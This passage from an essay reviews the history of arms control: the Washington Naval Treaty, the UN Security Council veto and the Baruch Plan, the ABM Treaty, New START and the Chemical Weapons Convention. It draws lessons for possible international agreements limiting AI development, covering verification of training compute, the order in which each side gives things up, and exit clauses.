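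Japan won the right to more than 60% of the American tonnage in smaller ships, but the treaty still bitterly divided its navy. After Japan occupied Manchuria, cooperation with Britain and the United States became harder to defend at home. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would withdraw, and the Washington treaty ended for all parties two years later.

According to Maurer and Maurer, Japan's naval leaders had decided that American wealth would not matter much if American politicians would not spend it on ships. At first they seemed to be right, because Franklin Roosevelt held back construction in the hope of drawing Japan into new talks. In the late 1930s he ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could build, and in December 1941 Japan attacked before the Americans could finish it.

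### Did the treaty restrain the United States?

Bruce Berkowitz argued in *Calculated Risks* (1987) that the treaty may have been irrelevant, because domestic politics in all three countries ruled out heavy spending on battleships anyway. The American record offers some support for this. Congress spent about $350 million a year on the navy through the 1920s, with little change after the treaty, and did not build all the ships the treaty allowed.

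John Maurer disagrees in his chapter of the 1994 collection. Britain had tried and failed twice in 1919 to reach a naval agreement with the United States. In 1921 most officials expected any deal to let the Americans finish the ships in their 1916 program, while Britain planned to build at least eight of its own. Another year of construction would also have made the American and Japanese ships harder to give up.

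Berkowitz also assumes that each country's naval budget did not depend on the others'. The cruiser vote of 1929 suggests otherwise, since Congress had shown little interest in building until the Geneva talks failed. If Britain and Japan had gone ahead with their battleships in 1922, Congress might have paid for American ones too. The treaty removed that pressure, so it probably did change what the United States built.

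There is less evidence that the treaty could bind the United States when compliance required a significant sacrifice. The closest test was the ban on fortifications. In 1930 some senators argued that the United States should refuse to keep the ban if Japan would not accept 60% of the American level in smaller ships. President Herbert Hoover's administration badly wanted the London treaty and did not make that threat. But Congress might not have paid for the bases even without the ban. Japan faced a clearer conflict between the treaty and its ambitions, and it withdrew under the exit clause.

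### Battleships and AI training sites

Both supporters and opponents of limits on AI cite the naval treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, points to the naval treaty's table naming the ships to be scrapped. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, an American think tank, treats the naval treaty as a warning that harmless talks can lead to binding limits, which rivals could use to catch up. The history supports this warning only in part. The treaty kept Japan well below the United States in battleships for as long as it lasted, and the Americans fell behind in cruisers because they chose not to build ones the treaty allowed.

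Large training sites share the visibility that made the treaty workable. According to an article in War on the Rocks, monitoring their computing power is "moderately transparent". Their construction also gives rivals some warning.

That warning is less useful once the data centre exists. A battleship under construction was recognisable as a warship, but an operator could start a forbidden training run in a data centre built for ordinary customers without changing the building. Rivals would have to find out what the chips were doing, perhaps within months. This is more intrusive than counting hulls in a shipyard, so the conflict between proof and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, and that *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) also cites, is more severe for AI.

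A breach of an AI agreement could also do more harm before other states responded. One extra battleship would not have won a war, and rivals could have built another. Rivals could likewise respond to a forbidden training run with runs of their own if it gave its owner only a few months' lead, but they would be too late if it produced a decisive strategic advantage.

AI developers could probably also shift to less restricted work faster than navies did. Navies that switched to cruisers had to build new ships, whereas a developer could put the same chips to a different use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concentrates on pre-training, the first large stage of training, but warns that governments may later need to coordinate on post-training, which modifies an existing model, and on inference, which means running it. The draft superintelligence agreement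 would already ban large post-training runs on older models, but it accepts that governments cannot stop people using models whose weights are public.

The United States also has a stronger bargaining position in AI than either leading naval power had in 1921. Britain had the largest fleet but expected to lose an arms race, and the United States expected to win but was still behind. In AI the United States has the lead and the means to keep it, so it has less reason to accept parity. It might instead offer China a fixed lower share, as it did Japan. Maurer and Maurer argue that major arms control agreements have depended on rivals' fear of American power. Japan accepted its lower share when it expected to lose an arms race, and gave notice of withdrawal less than 13 years later, when its naval leaders doubted that the United States would compete.

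## The United Nations veto and the Baruch Plan

In June 1945 the main victors of the Second World War signed a charter that let each of them veto any attempt by the new United Nations to punish it. A year later, in the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed to remove that veto for any state that broke a ban on atomic weapons, and to give up its own bombs once the ban was working. The plan had failed by early 1947, and the Charter's veto is still in force.

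### How the Charter protects five states

The UN Security Council has powers that the League's Council never had. It can order every member to cut off trade with a state that threatens the peace, and it can turn to military force if sanctions are not enough. Under Article 25, members promise to carry out its decisions. But under Article 27(3), a decision on anything except procedure originally needed seven of the Council's eleven votes (now nine of fifteen), including those of the permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any of the five can therefore defeat such a decision by voting against it. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on recommending a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions or force, so a permanent member accused of aggression can veto action against itself.

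The League of Nations had required unanimity for nearly every decision, but the UN Charter reserved the veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council. Each of them must also ratify any amendment to the Charter, so none can lose its veto without its consent.

Stalin resented the League's expulsion of the Soviet Union in 1939 for attacking Finland, and he reminded Roosevelt and Churchill of it at the Yalta conference in February 1945. The American reason for wanting a veto was closer to the one Lodge had given in 1919. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study written for Congress, quotes the historian Ruth Russell on how American experts searched at length for a voting rule that could override at least one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let the Council order American troops into action without American consent, and because nobody thought Congress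 would agree to it. With the veto in place, the Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

The smaller states fought the veto at the San Francisco conference, where fifty governments finished the Charter between April and June 1945. They complained that the text declared all members equal but exempted five from its penalties. A great power could also use its veto to protect a friendly government, or to stop the Council from trying to mediate. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, accepted a veto over the use of force but wanted to remove it from peaceful settlement. The great powers replied that an investigation could start a chain of events that ended in enforcement, so they needed the veto from the beginning.

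Tom Connally, an American senator, told the delegates that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then ripped up a draft in front of them. Evatt's amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. The great powers knew that the smaller states wanted the organisation more than they disliked the veto.

### Claude's defence of the veto

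Inis Claude saw the veto as an admission that the UN could not be used against a great power, but also as a sensible precaution. Without it, a majority on the Council could vote to use force against the Soviet Union. Because the Soviet Union had the means to resist and no intention of submitting, the majority would then have to fight a world war in the UN's name or back down. Claude thought a deadlocked Council was better than either outcome. The veto also gives a great power less reason to leave the UN, as Japan, Germany and Italy had left the League.

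This is a strong argument against ordering an attack on a great power, but a much weaker one for vetoes that protect a client state or stop an inquiry, since acting in those cases carries little risk of a world war. Evatt's amendment tried to separate the two uses of the veto.

The veto also blocks only the Security Council, so a stronger state can still restrain a country that uses it. In 1956 Britain and France vetoed a resolution calling for Israel to withdraw from Egypt and for other states to stay out, and then attacked Egypt themselves. They halted within days, largely because the United States refused to help Britain defend the pound. No country had that kind of leverage over the United States.

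### Nicaragua v. United States

In the early 1980s, the United States armed and financed the Contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In early 1984, the CIA organised the mining of Nicaraguan harbours. That April, Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. It relied partly on a 1946 declaration in which the United States had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, which allowed other states that had also accepted it to bring cases against the United States.

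Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, the United States announced that its declaration accepting the court's compulsory jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. But it had promised in the declaration to give six months' notice before ending it, and the court held it to that promise. The United States stopped taking part in the case in January 1985, and in October it gave notice that it was withdrawing from compulsory jurisdiction. The withdrawal took effect in April 1986, and the United States has not accepted compulsory jurisdiction since.

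On 27 June 1986, the court ruled by 12 votes to 3 that the United States had unlawfully intervened in Nicaragua by training, arming and financing the Contras, and had unlawfully used force by attacking Nicaraguan territory and laying the mines. The court rejected the United States' defence that it was helping El Salvador resist an attack, and ruled that it had to stop and pay compensation. The court did not hold the United States responsible for everything the Contras did, because the evidence did not show that it had controlled their operations.

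When a state ignores a judgment, the winner can ask the Security Council to enforce it under Article 94. On 28 October 1986, eleven members voted for a resolution calling on the United States to comply fully and immediately with the judgment against it. Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States vetoed the resolution with the only vote against. Although it was a party to the dispute, the United States did not have to abstain, because Article 94 falls outside the Charter's chapter on peaceful settlement. The General Assembly then made a similar appeal by 94 votes to 3, but it could only recommend compliance.

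The ruling had little visible effect on American policy. The House of Representatives had approved $100 million for the Contras two days before the judgment, and the Senate followed in August. The House refused further military aid in February 1988, but by then the US government had been caught secretly funding the Contras with money from arms sales to Iran, and Central American presidents had agreed on a peace plan. The mining had ended before the judges ruled on it, and the Senate had condemned it by 84 votes to 12 the day after Nicaragua filed its case. Nicaragua elected a government friendlier to Washington in 1990 and dropped its claim the next year, and the United States never paid. The judgment had more effect on the law, and lawyers still cite it as a leading authority on when states may use force.

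The case only weakly supports Claude's defence of the veto. The resolution contained no sanctions, and no member was going to fight the United States over Nicaragua, so the veto spared Washington embarrassment but did not prevent a war. Removing the veto would probably have changed little, because a government that had ignored the court could have ignored the Council too. The United States had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction for nearly forty years, and withdrew when doing so no longer suited its interests.

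### What the United States offered in 1946

The first atomic test took place three weeks after delegates signed the UN Charter. In January 1946 the UN set up an Atomic Energy Commission of the eleven Security Council members and Canada to work out how to keep atomic energy peaceful.

The American proposal began with a report that March by a State Department committee and its board of consultants. Dean Acheson led the committee, and David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, led the board. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the board's leading scientist. The consultants thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs. They wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant run by anyone else would then be a breach, whatever its operator claimed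 it was for.

The Authority would spread its plants among several countries. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which studies the period for lessons about AI, describes the purpose as a strategic balance. If one government seized the plants on its soil, others would still have plants on theirs. The consultants estimated that the government would need about a year to produce bombs, during which the other countries could go to war. This came close to a self-enforcing agreement, since breaking it first would bring little advantage. A history by Los Alamos National Laboratory compares the report to the Geneva Protocol, because it relied on openness and cooperation instead of immediate punishment.

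Part of the design depended on "denaturing", or mixing reactor fuel with other material to make it useless for weapons. The consultants admitted that a skilled team could reverse the process. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the hope placed in denaturing misguided, and add that a technology is easier to control when its dangerous uses can be separated cleanly from its useful ones.

President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and made his own changes. Under his version, private companies could keep a role in mining and refining, and the Authority would license and inspect less dangerous work without owning it.

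On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the Commission that the United States would stop making atomic bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its knowledge of how to make them. The speech, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), made all three promises conditional on governments first agreeing on an adequate system of control, putting it into effective operation and setting up punishments for violators. The Authority would have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives, so that it could recognise a secret weapons project.

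### Punishment without a veto

Baruch's largest addition was enforcement. He listed five offences, including possessing a bomb, seizing a plant that belonged to the Authority and interfering with the Authority's work. He wanted penalties to follow as quickly and certainly as possible. A government that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Baruch said there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," and under his plan the Security Council would decide on the punishment without any permanent member being able to block it.

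According to Wu, Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups had unanimously opposed the sanctions, apparently because they thought sanctions were unworkable in the politics of the time. They accepted that their own plan provided only a warning, but argued that absolute security was impossible. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz also had doubts. Baruch went to Truman, who sided with him.

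Critics pointed out that the veto would hardly matter once a signatory had broken the treaty. Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, wrote that the other signatories would then be free to do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war. The American delegation had already suggested, in a memorandum of 12 July 1946, that the treaty might count certain preparations for atomic war as an "armed attack", which would allow states to act in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter without waiting for the Council.

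The plan also required the United States to give up its veto on atomic matters, but this was a much smaller sacrifice than the one it asked of the Soviet Union. A Security Council resolution needed seven votes out of eleven, and in 1946 the Soviet Union could rely on only one other member, Poland. It therefore had no prospect of passing a resolution against the United States, which could realistically hope to gather seven votes against the Soviet Union.

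Even with the votes, the Council would have struggled to punish the Americans. The consultants had not planned for an international stock of bombs, so any war to punish the US would have been a conventional one against the world's largest economy. Giving the Authority its own bombs would have solved that problem by creating a body that could threaten everyone. The consultants' report did not settle whether the existing American bombs should be destroyed or passed to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think it was probably vague on purpose, because each option had some American supporters.

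### Who would give up power first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. States would first sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing ones within three months. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to make sure states complied. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain in place.

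| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Early steps | Create the Authority and survey the world's uranium and thorium | Ban atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Disposed of once controls work | Destroyed within three months |
| International controls | In place before disarmament | Negotiated after the ban |
| Punishment | Security Council, with no veto | National courts, and a Security Council with the veto |
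| If the process stops halfway | The Soviet Union has revealed its resources and America still has bombs | America has no bombs and cannot check Soviet work |

Wallace compared the Soviet position to a card game in which Moscow held only two cards: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium deposits. Under the Baruch Plan, it would have to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process with little loss. The Soviet Union could not take its information back, and an enemy could use it to choose bombing targets. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the plan let the Americans go on making bombs through most of the transition. In July 1946, less than a month after Baruch's speech, the United States tested one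 at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

Gromyko's plan would have left the United States militarily exposed. Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research and sat on Acheson's committee, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept large armies. If the United States gave up the bomb in a single step, the Soviet Union would be the stronger military power. The Soviet delegates acknowledged that a later agreement on inspection might never come.

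A little arithmetic shows how two governments could both want control and still reject each other's plans. Suppose a state gains G if the whole process succeeds and loses L if it takes its step and the other side then quits. If it thinks the other side will finish the process with probability q, it should go ahead when qG is at least (1 − q)L, which gives

q ≥ L/(G + L).

Suppose each state gains 10 (G) if the other keeps the agreement. If the other breaks it, the loss (L) is 20 for the state that moves first and 5 for the state that moves second. The first mover then needs to be at least 67% confident that the other will comply, and the second mover only 33%. If each is 50% confident, each will accept only the plan in which it moves second.

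The obvious remedy is for the two sides to trade a few bombs for access to a few mines at a time. If this reduced L to 8 for both, the required confidence would fall to about 44% and both would proceed. But this was hard to do with the American stockpile. The United States had about seven bombs in January 1946, a number so secret that American war planners assumed they had 196, and the first trade would have helped to reveal how few there were.

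Baruch never said at what stage the bombs would be destroyed. The majority on the Commission said only that it should happen when the safeguards in operation "provided security for all participating states". In the second year of talks, the delegates could not even agree on what "destruction" of a bomb meant.

### Why Moscow expected an American authority

Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, wrote in 1946 that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. The United States and its friends had a majority in every UN body that might supervise it. The Authority also had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, and most people with that knowledge then worked for the American government or its close allies.

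The Authority's foreign staff would have managed plants in the Soviet Union, searched for uranium there and travelled freely enough to look for secret work. Wu links Soviet resistance to an old fear of foreign intrusion that the German invasion had worsened. She reports a suggestion that Moscow might have accepted more inspection if Washington had recognised Eastern Europe as a Soviet sphere of influence, but notes that nobody can prove or disprove it.

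The Soviet position moved a little. In October 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly. After the Americans objected that his proposals did not mention international control, he asked Stalin in November for permission to add permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin agreed, according to cables published with the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. In 1947 the Soviet delegation proposed that the control body could take some decisions by majority vote. Wu thinks the Americans might have explored this offer, since it would have moved the argument away from the veto. But Soviet delegates would accept only periodic inspections, refused to let inspectors stay permanently in the country and offered little on how to find undeclared plants.

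At the end of December 1946, the Commission approved a report based on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The result supported Moscow's fear of being outvoted under majority rule. Baruch resigned after the vote. The report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it, so the plan to suspend the veto needed Soviet consent even though the Soviet Union wanted to keep the veto. In March 1947 the Council sent the matter back to the Commission, which reported a stalemate in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

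### Was the American offer sincere?

Historians disagree about whether the American proposal was sincere. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, mentions the possibility that Baruch designed his plan as an "obvious propaganda ploy". Zaidi and Dafoe believe that those who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report sincerely expected it to work. They find Baruch weakly committed at best, because he and his team preferred no deal to a compromise and expected the United States to dominate in atomic weapons for decades. Truman was interested early in 1946 but lost interest by the middle of the year. In July he wrote to Baruch that America should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm.

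Truman's letter is compatible with a sincere but very demanding offer to give up the bomb in exchange for near certainty that nobody else could build one. That would have been a sacrifice, because the United States would have faced the Soviet army without the bomb. Wu cites the arms control historian Bernhard Bechhoefer, who wrote that by January 1947 American demobilisation had gone so far that Soviet acceptance of the plan would have left the United States "naked". Bechhoefer thought this might explain why the Americans were vague about the plan's stages, though he did not accuse them of bad faith.

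Soviet sincerity is at least as doubtful. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his weapons either. OSTI's *international control*, a US government history, notes that both countries continued their weapons programmes during the talks. Nobody knows what the United States would have done if Stalin had accepted the plan. The Senate would still have had to approve the treaty, and the United States could have stopped carrying it out at any stage before the last.

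American officials had less reason to compromise because they overestimated their lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He had access to secret information and could win arguments by telling opponents that they did not know the facts. In September 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet test came about four years after the first American one.

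While the United States still had a monopoly on atomic weapons, several American generals favoured a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for threatening war as part of a plan for world peace. Zaidi and Dafoe explain American restraint partly by the public's weariness of war and partly by the same confidence in a long lead. The United States also had few bombs, only 13 at the end of 1947, and did not know where the main Soviet atomic sites were.

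### What the failure suggests for AI

Zaidi and Dafoe draw some encouragement from the fact that the United States, while it alone had the atomic bomb, seriously discussed handing it to an international body. This would have sounded absurd a few years earlier. They attribute the change to the shock of the bomb and the recent war, and to scientists who campaigned for control. Hard-headed officials also supported the idea for a while, some because it was popular and some because they expected to blame Moscow when it failed. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore advise people who want to govern AI to build broad coalitions and expect some allies to leave when circumstances change.

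They also warn that secrecy gives power to those who control information and leads to bad decisions. But they do not think better policymaking would have saved the Baruch Plan. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests across Europe and Asia, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Moscow like a threat to its survival. Agreement would have required a very different world, such as one with two equally strong sides that could make equal cuts.

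Some differences between AI and atomic energy make international control even harder for AI. Private companies build most AI, and it was already valuable across the economy when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote. An international body that took over all dangerous AI work would therefore have to take over far more than a few uranium plants. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement.

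The order of steps would be a problem for an AI agreement too. If the United States asked China to list its data centres and chips before American laboratories slowed down, China could raise Wallace's objection that it was giving up its secrets while the United States remained free to withdraw. If the American laboratories stopped first, the United States could raise Bush's objection that it would lose its lead before it could check what China was doing. A pause might be easier to reverse than the destruction of a bomb, since a laboratory can restart a training run if it still has the chips. But a rival that used the pause to catch up would keep what it had learned.

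Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI that affects the leader's willingness to stop. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little to its security, so it can accept a limit without losing much. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would similarly stop being useful.

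## Nuclear and chemical arms treaties that limited the United States

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack. From 1972 they accepted limits on their missiles, and in the 1990s the United States promised to destroy all its chemical weapons. It kept most of these promises while the treaties were in force. But it left one treaty when Russia was weak, let another expire, and passed a law that allows the president to refuse inspections under a third.

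### Why two rivals chose to stay vulnerable

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It limited the interceptors that shoot down incoming missiles and barred both countries from building a defence of their whole territory. Each could have two defence sites until a 1974 protocol reduced this to one, with at most 100 interceptors. As Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* notes, the two countries also could not develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

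One reason to ban a defensive weapon is that a partial defence helps most when its owner attacks first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the victim's. A defence that can stop 80 warheads would do little against an attack by 1,000, but it would let through only 20 of the victim's remaining 100. To get 100 past the defence, the victim would need 180 surviving warheads, and therefore 1,800 before the attack. The other side might respond to those 800 extra warheads by building more of its own. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) gives the same reason for treating offensive and defensive weapons together. Each government left its own cities open to retaliation, which gave the other some evidence that it was not preparing to strike first.

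Each side used its own satellites and other intelligence to check compliance, and a joint commission discussed suspected breaches. The treaty set no penalties for a breach, but the other side could still respond to one. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, and this one was deep inside the Soviet Union. Moscow claimed it was for tracking satellites. The United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviets dealt with the radar. In 1989 they admitted that the radar violated the treaty and agreed to dismantle it.

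The treaty constrained the United States little at first. The country built its one permitted site at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the House of Representatives voted to close it the day after it became fully operational, because the system was expensive and the Soviets could easily overwhelm it. The Federation of American Scientists records that the site shut down in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow.

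The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty constrained the United States more after 1983, when Ronald Reagan announced a programme to defend the whole country against missiles. Two years later his administration claimed that the treaty allowed tests of space-based defences that used new technologies, such as lasers. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee from 1987, studied the record of the negotiations and the Senate's 1972 debate and rejected this reading. Congress then refused to pay for tests that broke the traditional reading. The treaty probably did change American behaviour, although it was enforced by Congress rather than the Soviet Union. Even so, the United States gave up fairly little, since no such defence was close to working.

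### How the United States left the ABM Treaty

Under Article XV of the ABM Treaty, either party could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests" (Dawn, *The ABM Treaty*, 2001). George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 so he could build a national defence against a small missile attack, for instance by North Korea. Thirty-two members of the House sued, arguing that he needed Congress's consent, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

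When the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty, Russia's economy was about 3% the size of the American one at market exchange rates, and many of its missiles were near the end of their service lives. When the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) in 1991, it said that an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty would be a reason to leave START. Russia did not carry out this threat, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* notes, and it signed another agreement on warheads with Bush in May 2002. It did abandon START II, which had never come into force and would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads each. Vladimir Putin called the American withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russia's security.

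Russia may have reacted mildly because it could not afford an arms race or because it did not need one. It still had thousands of warheads, and by the end of 2017 the United States had only 44 interceptors in its new system, fewer than the 100 the ABM Treaty had allowed at Grand Forks. Either way, the Bush administration could expect little harm from leaving the treaty.

Russia's response came much later. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and said Russia had developed them because the United States had left the ABM Treaty. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, demanded a new agreement that would cover Russia's "novel" systems. Putin may have exaggerated the connection, since Russia had other reasons to modernise. If he was even partly right, the threat of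 retaliation was real but too distant to influence the officials who decided to withdraw in 2001.

### New START and its inspections

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning warheads ready for use on long-range weapons. Each country could also have up to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers including those not in use. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, told Michigan Public (2026) that each side had deployed about 12,000 such warheads at the height of the Cold War.

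Each country could make 18 inspections a year at short notice. Ten of these could be at bases with deployed weapons, where the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. The covers were a practical solution to the conflict between proof and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe. Inspectors of AI training would need a similar way to learn how much computing a developer had used without learning how its model works.

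The two countries also exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about the movement and status of their weapons. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. Notifications and data exchanges continued until February 2023, when Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine as a condition for Russia's return. Russia stopped sending data and notifications, and the United States then withheld its own.

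Both governments said they would respect the numerical limits anyway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the State Department concluded that Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024 but committed no large-scale violation. The department had to rely on intelligence because American inspectors could no longer visit Russian bases.

New START restrained the United States less than it appeared to, because its limit on deployed strategic warheads was higher than the government thought it needed. In 2013 the Obama administration concluded that the country could go up to a third below that limit and still be secure. It did not make the cut alone, because it wanted Russia to make one too.

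### After New START expired

New START allowed one extension of five years, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin agreed to in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification, if the United States did the same. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

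DiNanno said an extension would not have served American interests. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, quotes his argument that the limits were "no longer relevant" because China was rapidly expanding its arsenal and Russia had many weapons the treaty did not cover. China refused to join negotiations. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that China's ambassador for disarmament, Shen Jian, said the United States and Russia had to make cuts first.

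Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. American officials made no such promise, but so far the United States seems to have stayed within them too. *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026*, an annual paper by staff of the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the United States has 400 warheads deployed on land-based missiles and about 970 on submarines. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, and the United States had 43 deployed heavy bombers in September 2022. Adding these gives a total of about 1,413 warheads, below the old limit of 1,550.

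The United States is preparing for a larger nuclear arsenal. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the navy had closed to comply with New START, with work to begin after 1 March 2026. In March the administration announced a nuclear review that will consider a larger and more varied arsenal, according to *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's account of a Foreign Affairs article.

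The United States and Russia could each add warheads to their existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could add up to 400 on land and realistically another 400 to 500 at sea, while Russia could add about 400 on land and 200 to 300 at sea. Both could also load hundreds of weapons onto their bombers within weeks. Gottemoeller warned the Senate that Russia could get ahead early in a race to add warheads. Unlike in 2001, Russia could now respond to an American expansion quickly and in kind.

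Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable, and Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply with the summit's decisions, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, either with the United States alone or with China included, according to RIA Novosti's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

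In *The 700 Club* (2026), arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis proposes an immediate pledge by the presidents of the United States, Russia and China to keep each country at or below 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. He puts the United States at 659, Russia at 540 and China at about 492, so nobody would have to dismantle anything, and the missiles and bombers could be counted by satellite. The American and Russian totals date from September 2022, when the two governments last exchanged figures. Lewis admits that his limit would not stop China from adding warheads. He wants to allow time for talks before the three countries commit to building more.

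### What exit clauses allow

The Americans left the ABM Treaty lawfully, and most arms control treaties contain a similar clause.

| Treaty | Notice required | American position |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 6 months | Left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 6 months | Left in August 2019 |
| New START | 3 months | Stayed until it expired |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | Still a member |

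All four treaties let a government withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The INF Treaty, signed in 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States left it after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, so its withdrawal was at least partly a response to a breach. When the United States announced in 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, it did not need to accuse Russia of any violation.

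An exit clause can still make a treaty more useful. Governments may accept stricter limits if they know they can leave, and the notice period gives the other parties warning. They get more warning when the forbidden weapon takes years to build. The United States installed its first interceptor in Alaska in July 2004, more than two and a half years after Bush gave notice of withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. But a state leaving an AI treaty with six months' notice could prepare data and chips during that time and start a forbidden training run the day after its withdrawal took effect.

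Congress has tried to make leaving treaties harder. In 2019 it passed a law requiring the administration to tell Congress 120 days before giving notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights over members' territory. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting the 120 days, and the United States left that November.

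### Destroying the chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, bans members from making, keeping or using chemical weapons and requires them to destroy those they have. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to watch the destruction and to visit chemical plants. The United States declared more than 27,000 tonnes of chemical agents. On 7 July 2023, workers in Kentucky destroyed the country's last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin.

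Like the INF Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention required the United States to give up a whole class of weapon, but the country had already started to destroy its chemical arms. In 1985 Congress ordered the army to destroy nearly all its older chemical weapons, some of which were leaking, as part of a bargain that allowed the production of new ones. George H. W. Bush stopped that production in 1990. In 1991 he promised to give up chemical weapons completely, even for retaliation against a chemical attack, once the convention was in force. By then American commanders had little use for chemical weapons, because they had accurate conventional weapons and could deter attacks with nuclear ones.

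The United States missed the Chemical Weapons Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying its stockpile, with about a tenth left. Congress had made the army look for alternatives to incineration after people living near the depots objected, and the new plants took years to build. The other members required extra reports on the remaining work but imposed no penalty. They had little reason to suspect that the Americans wanted to keep the weapons, and international inspectors were watching the stockpile shrink.

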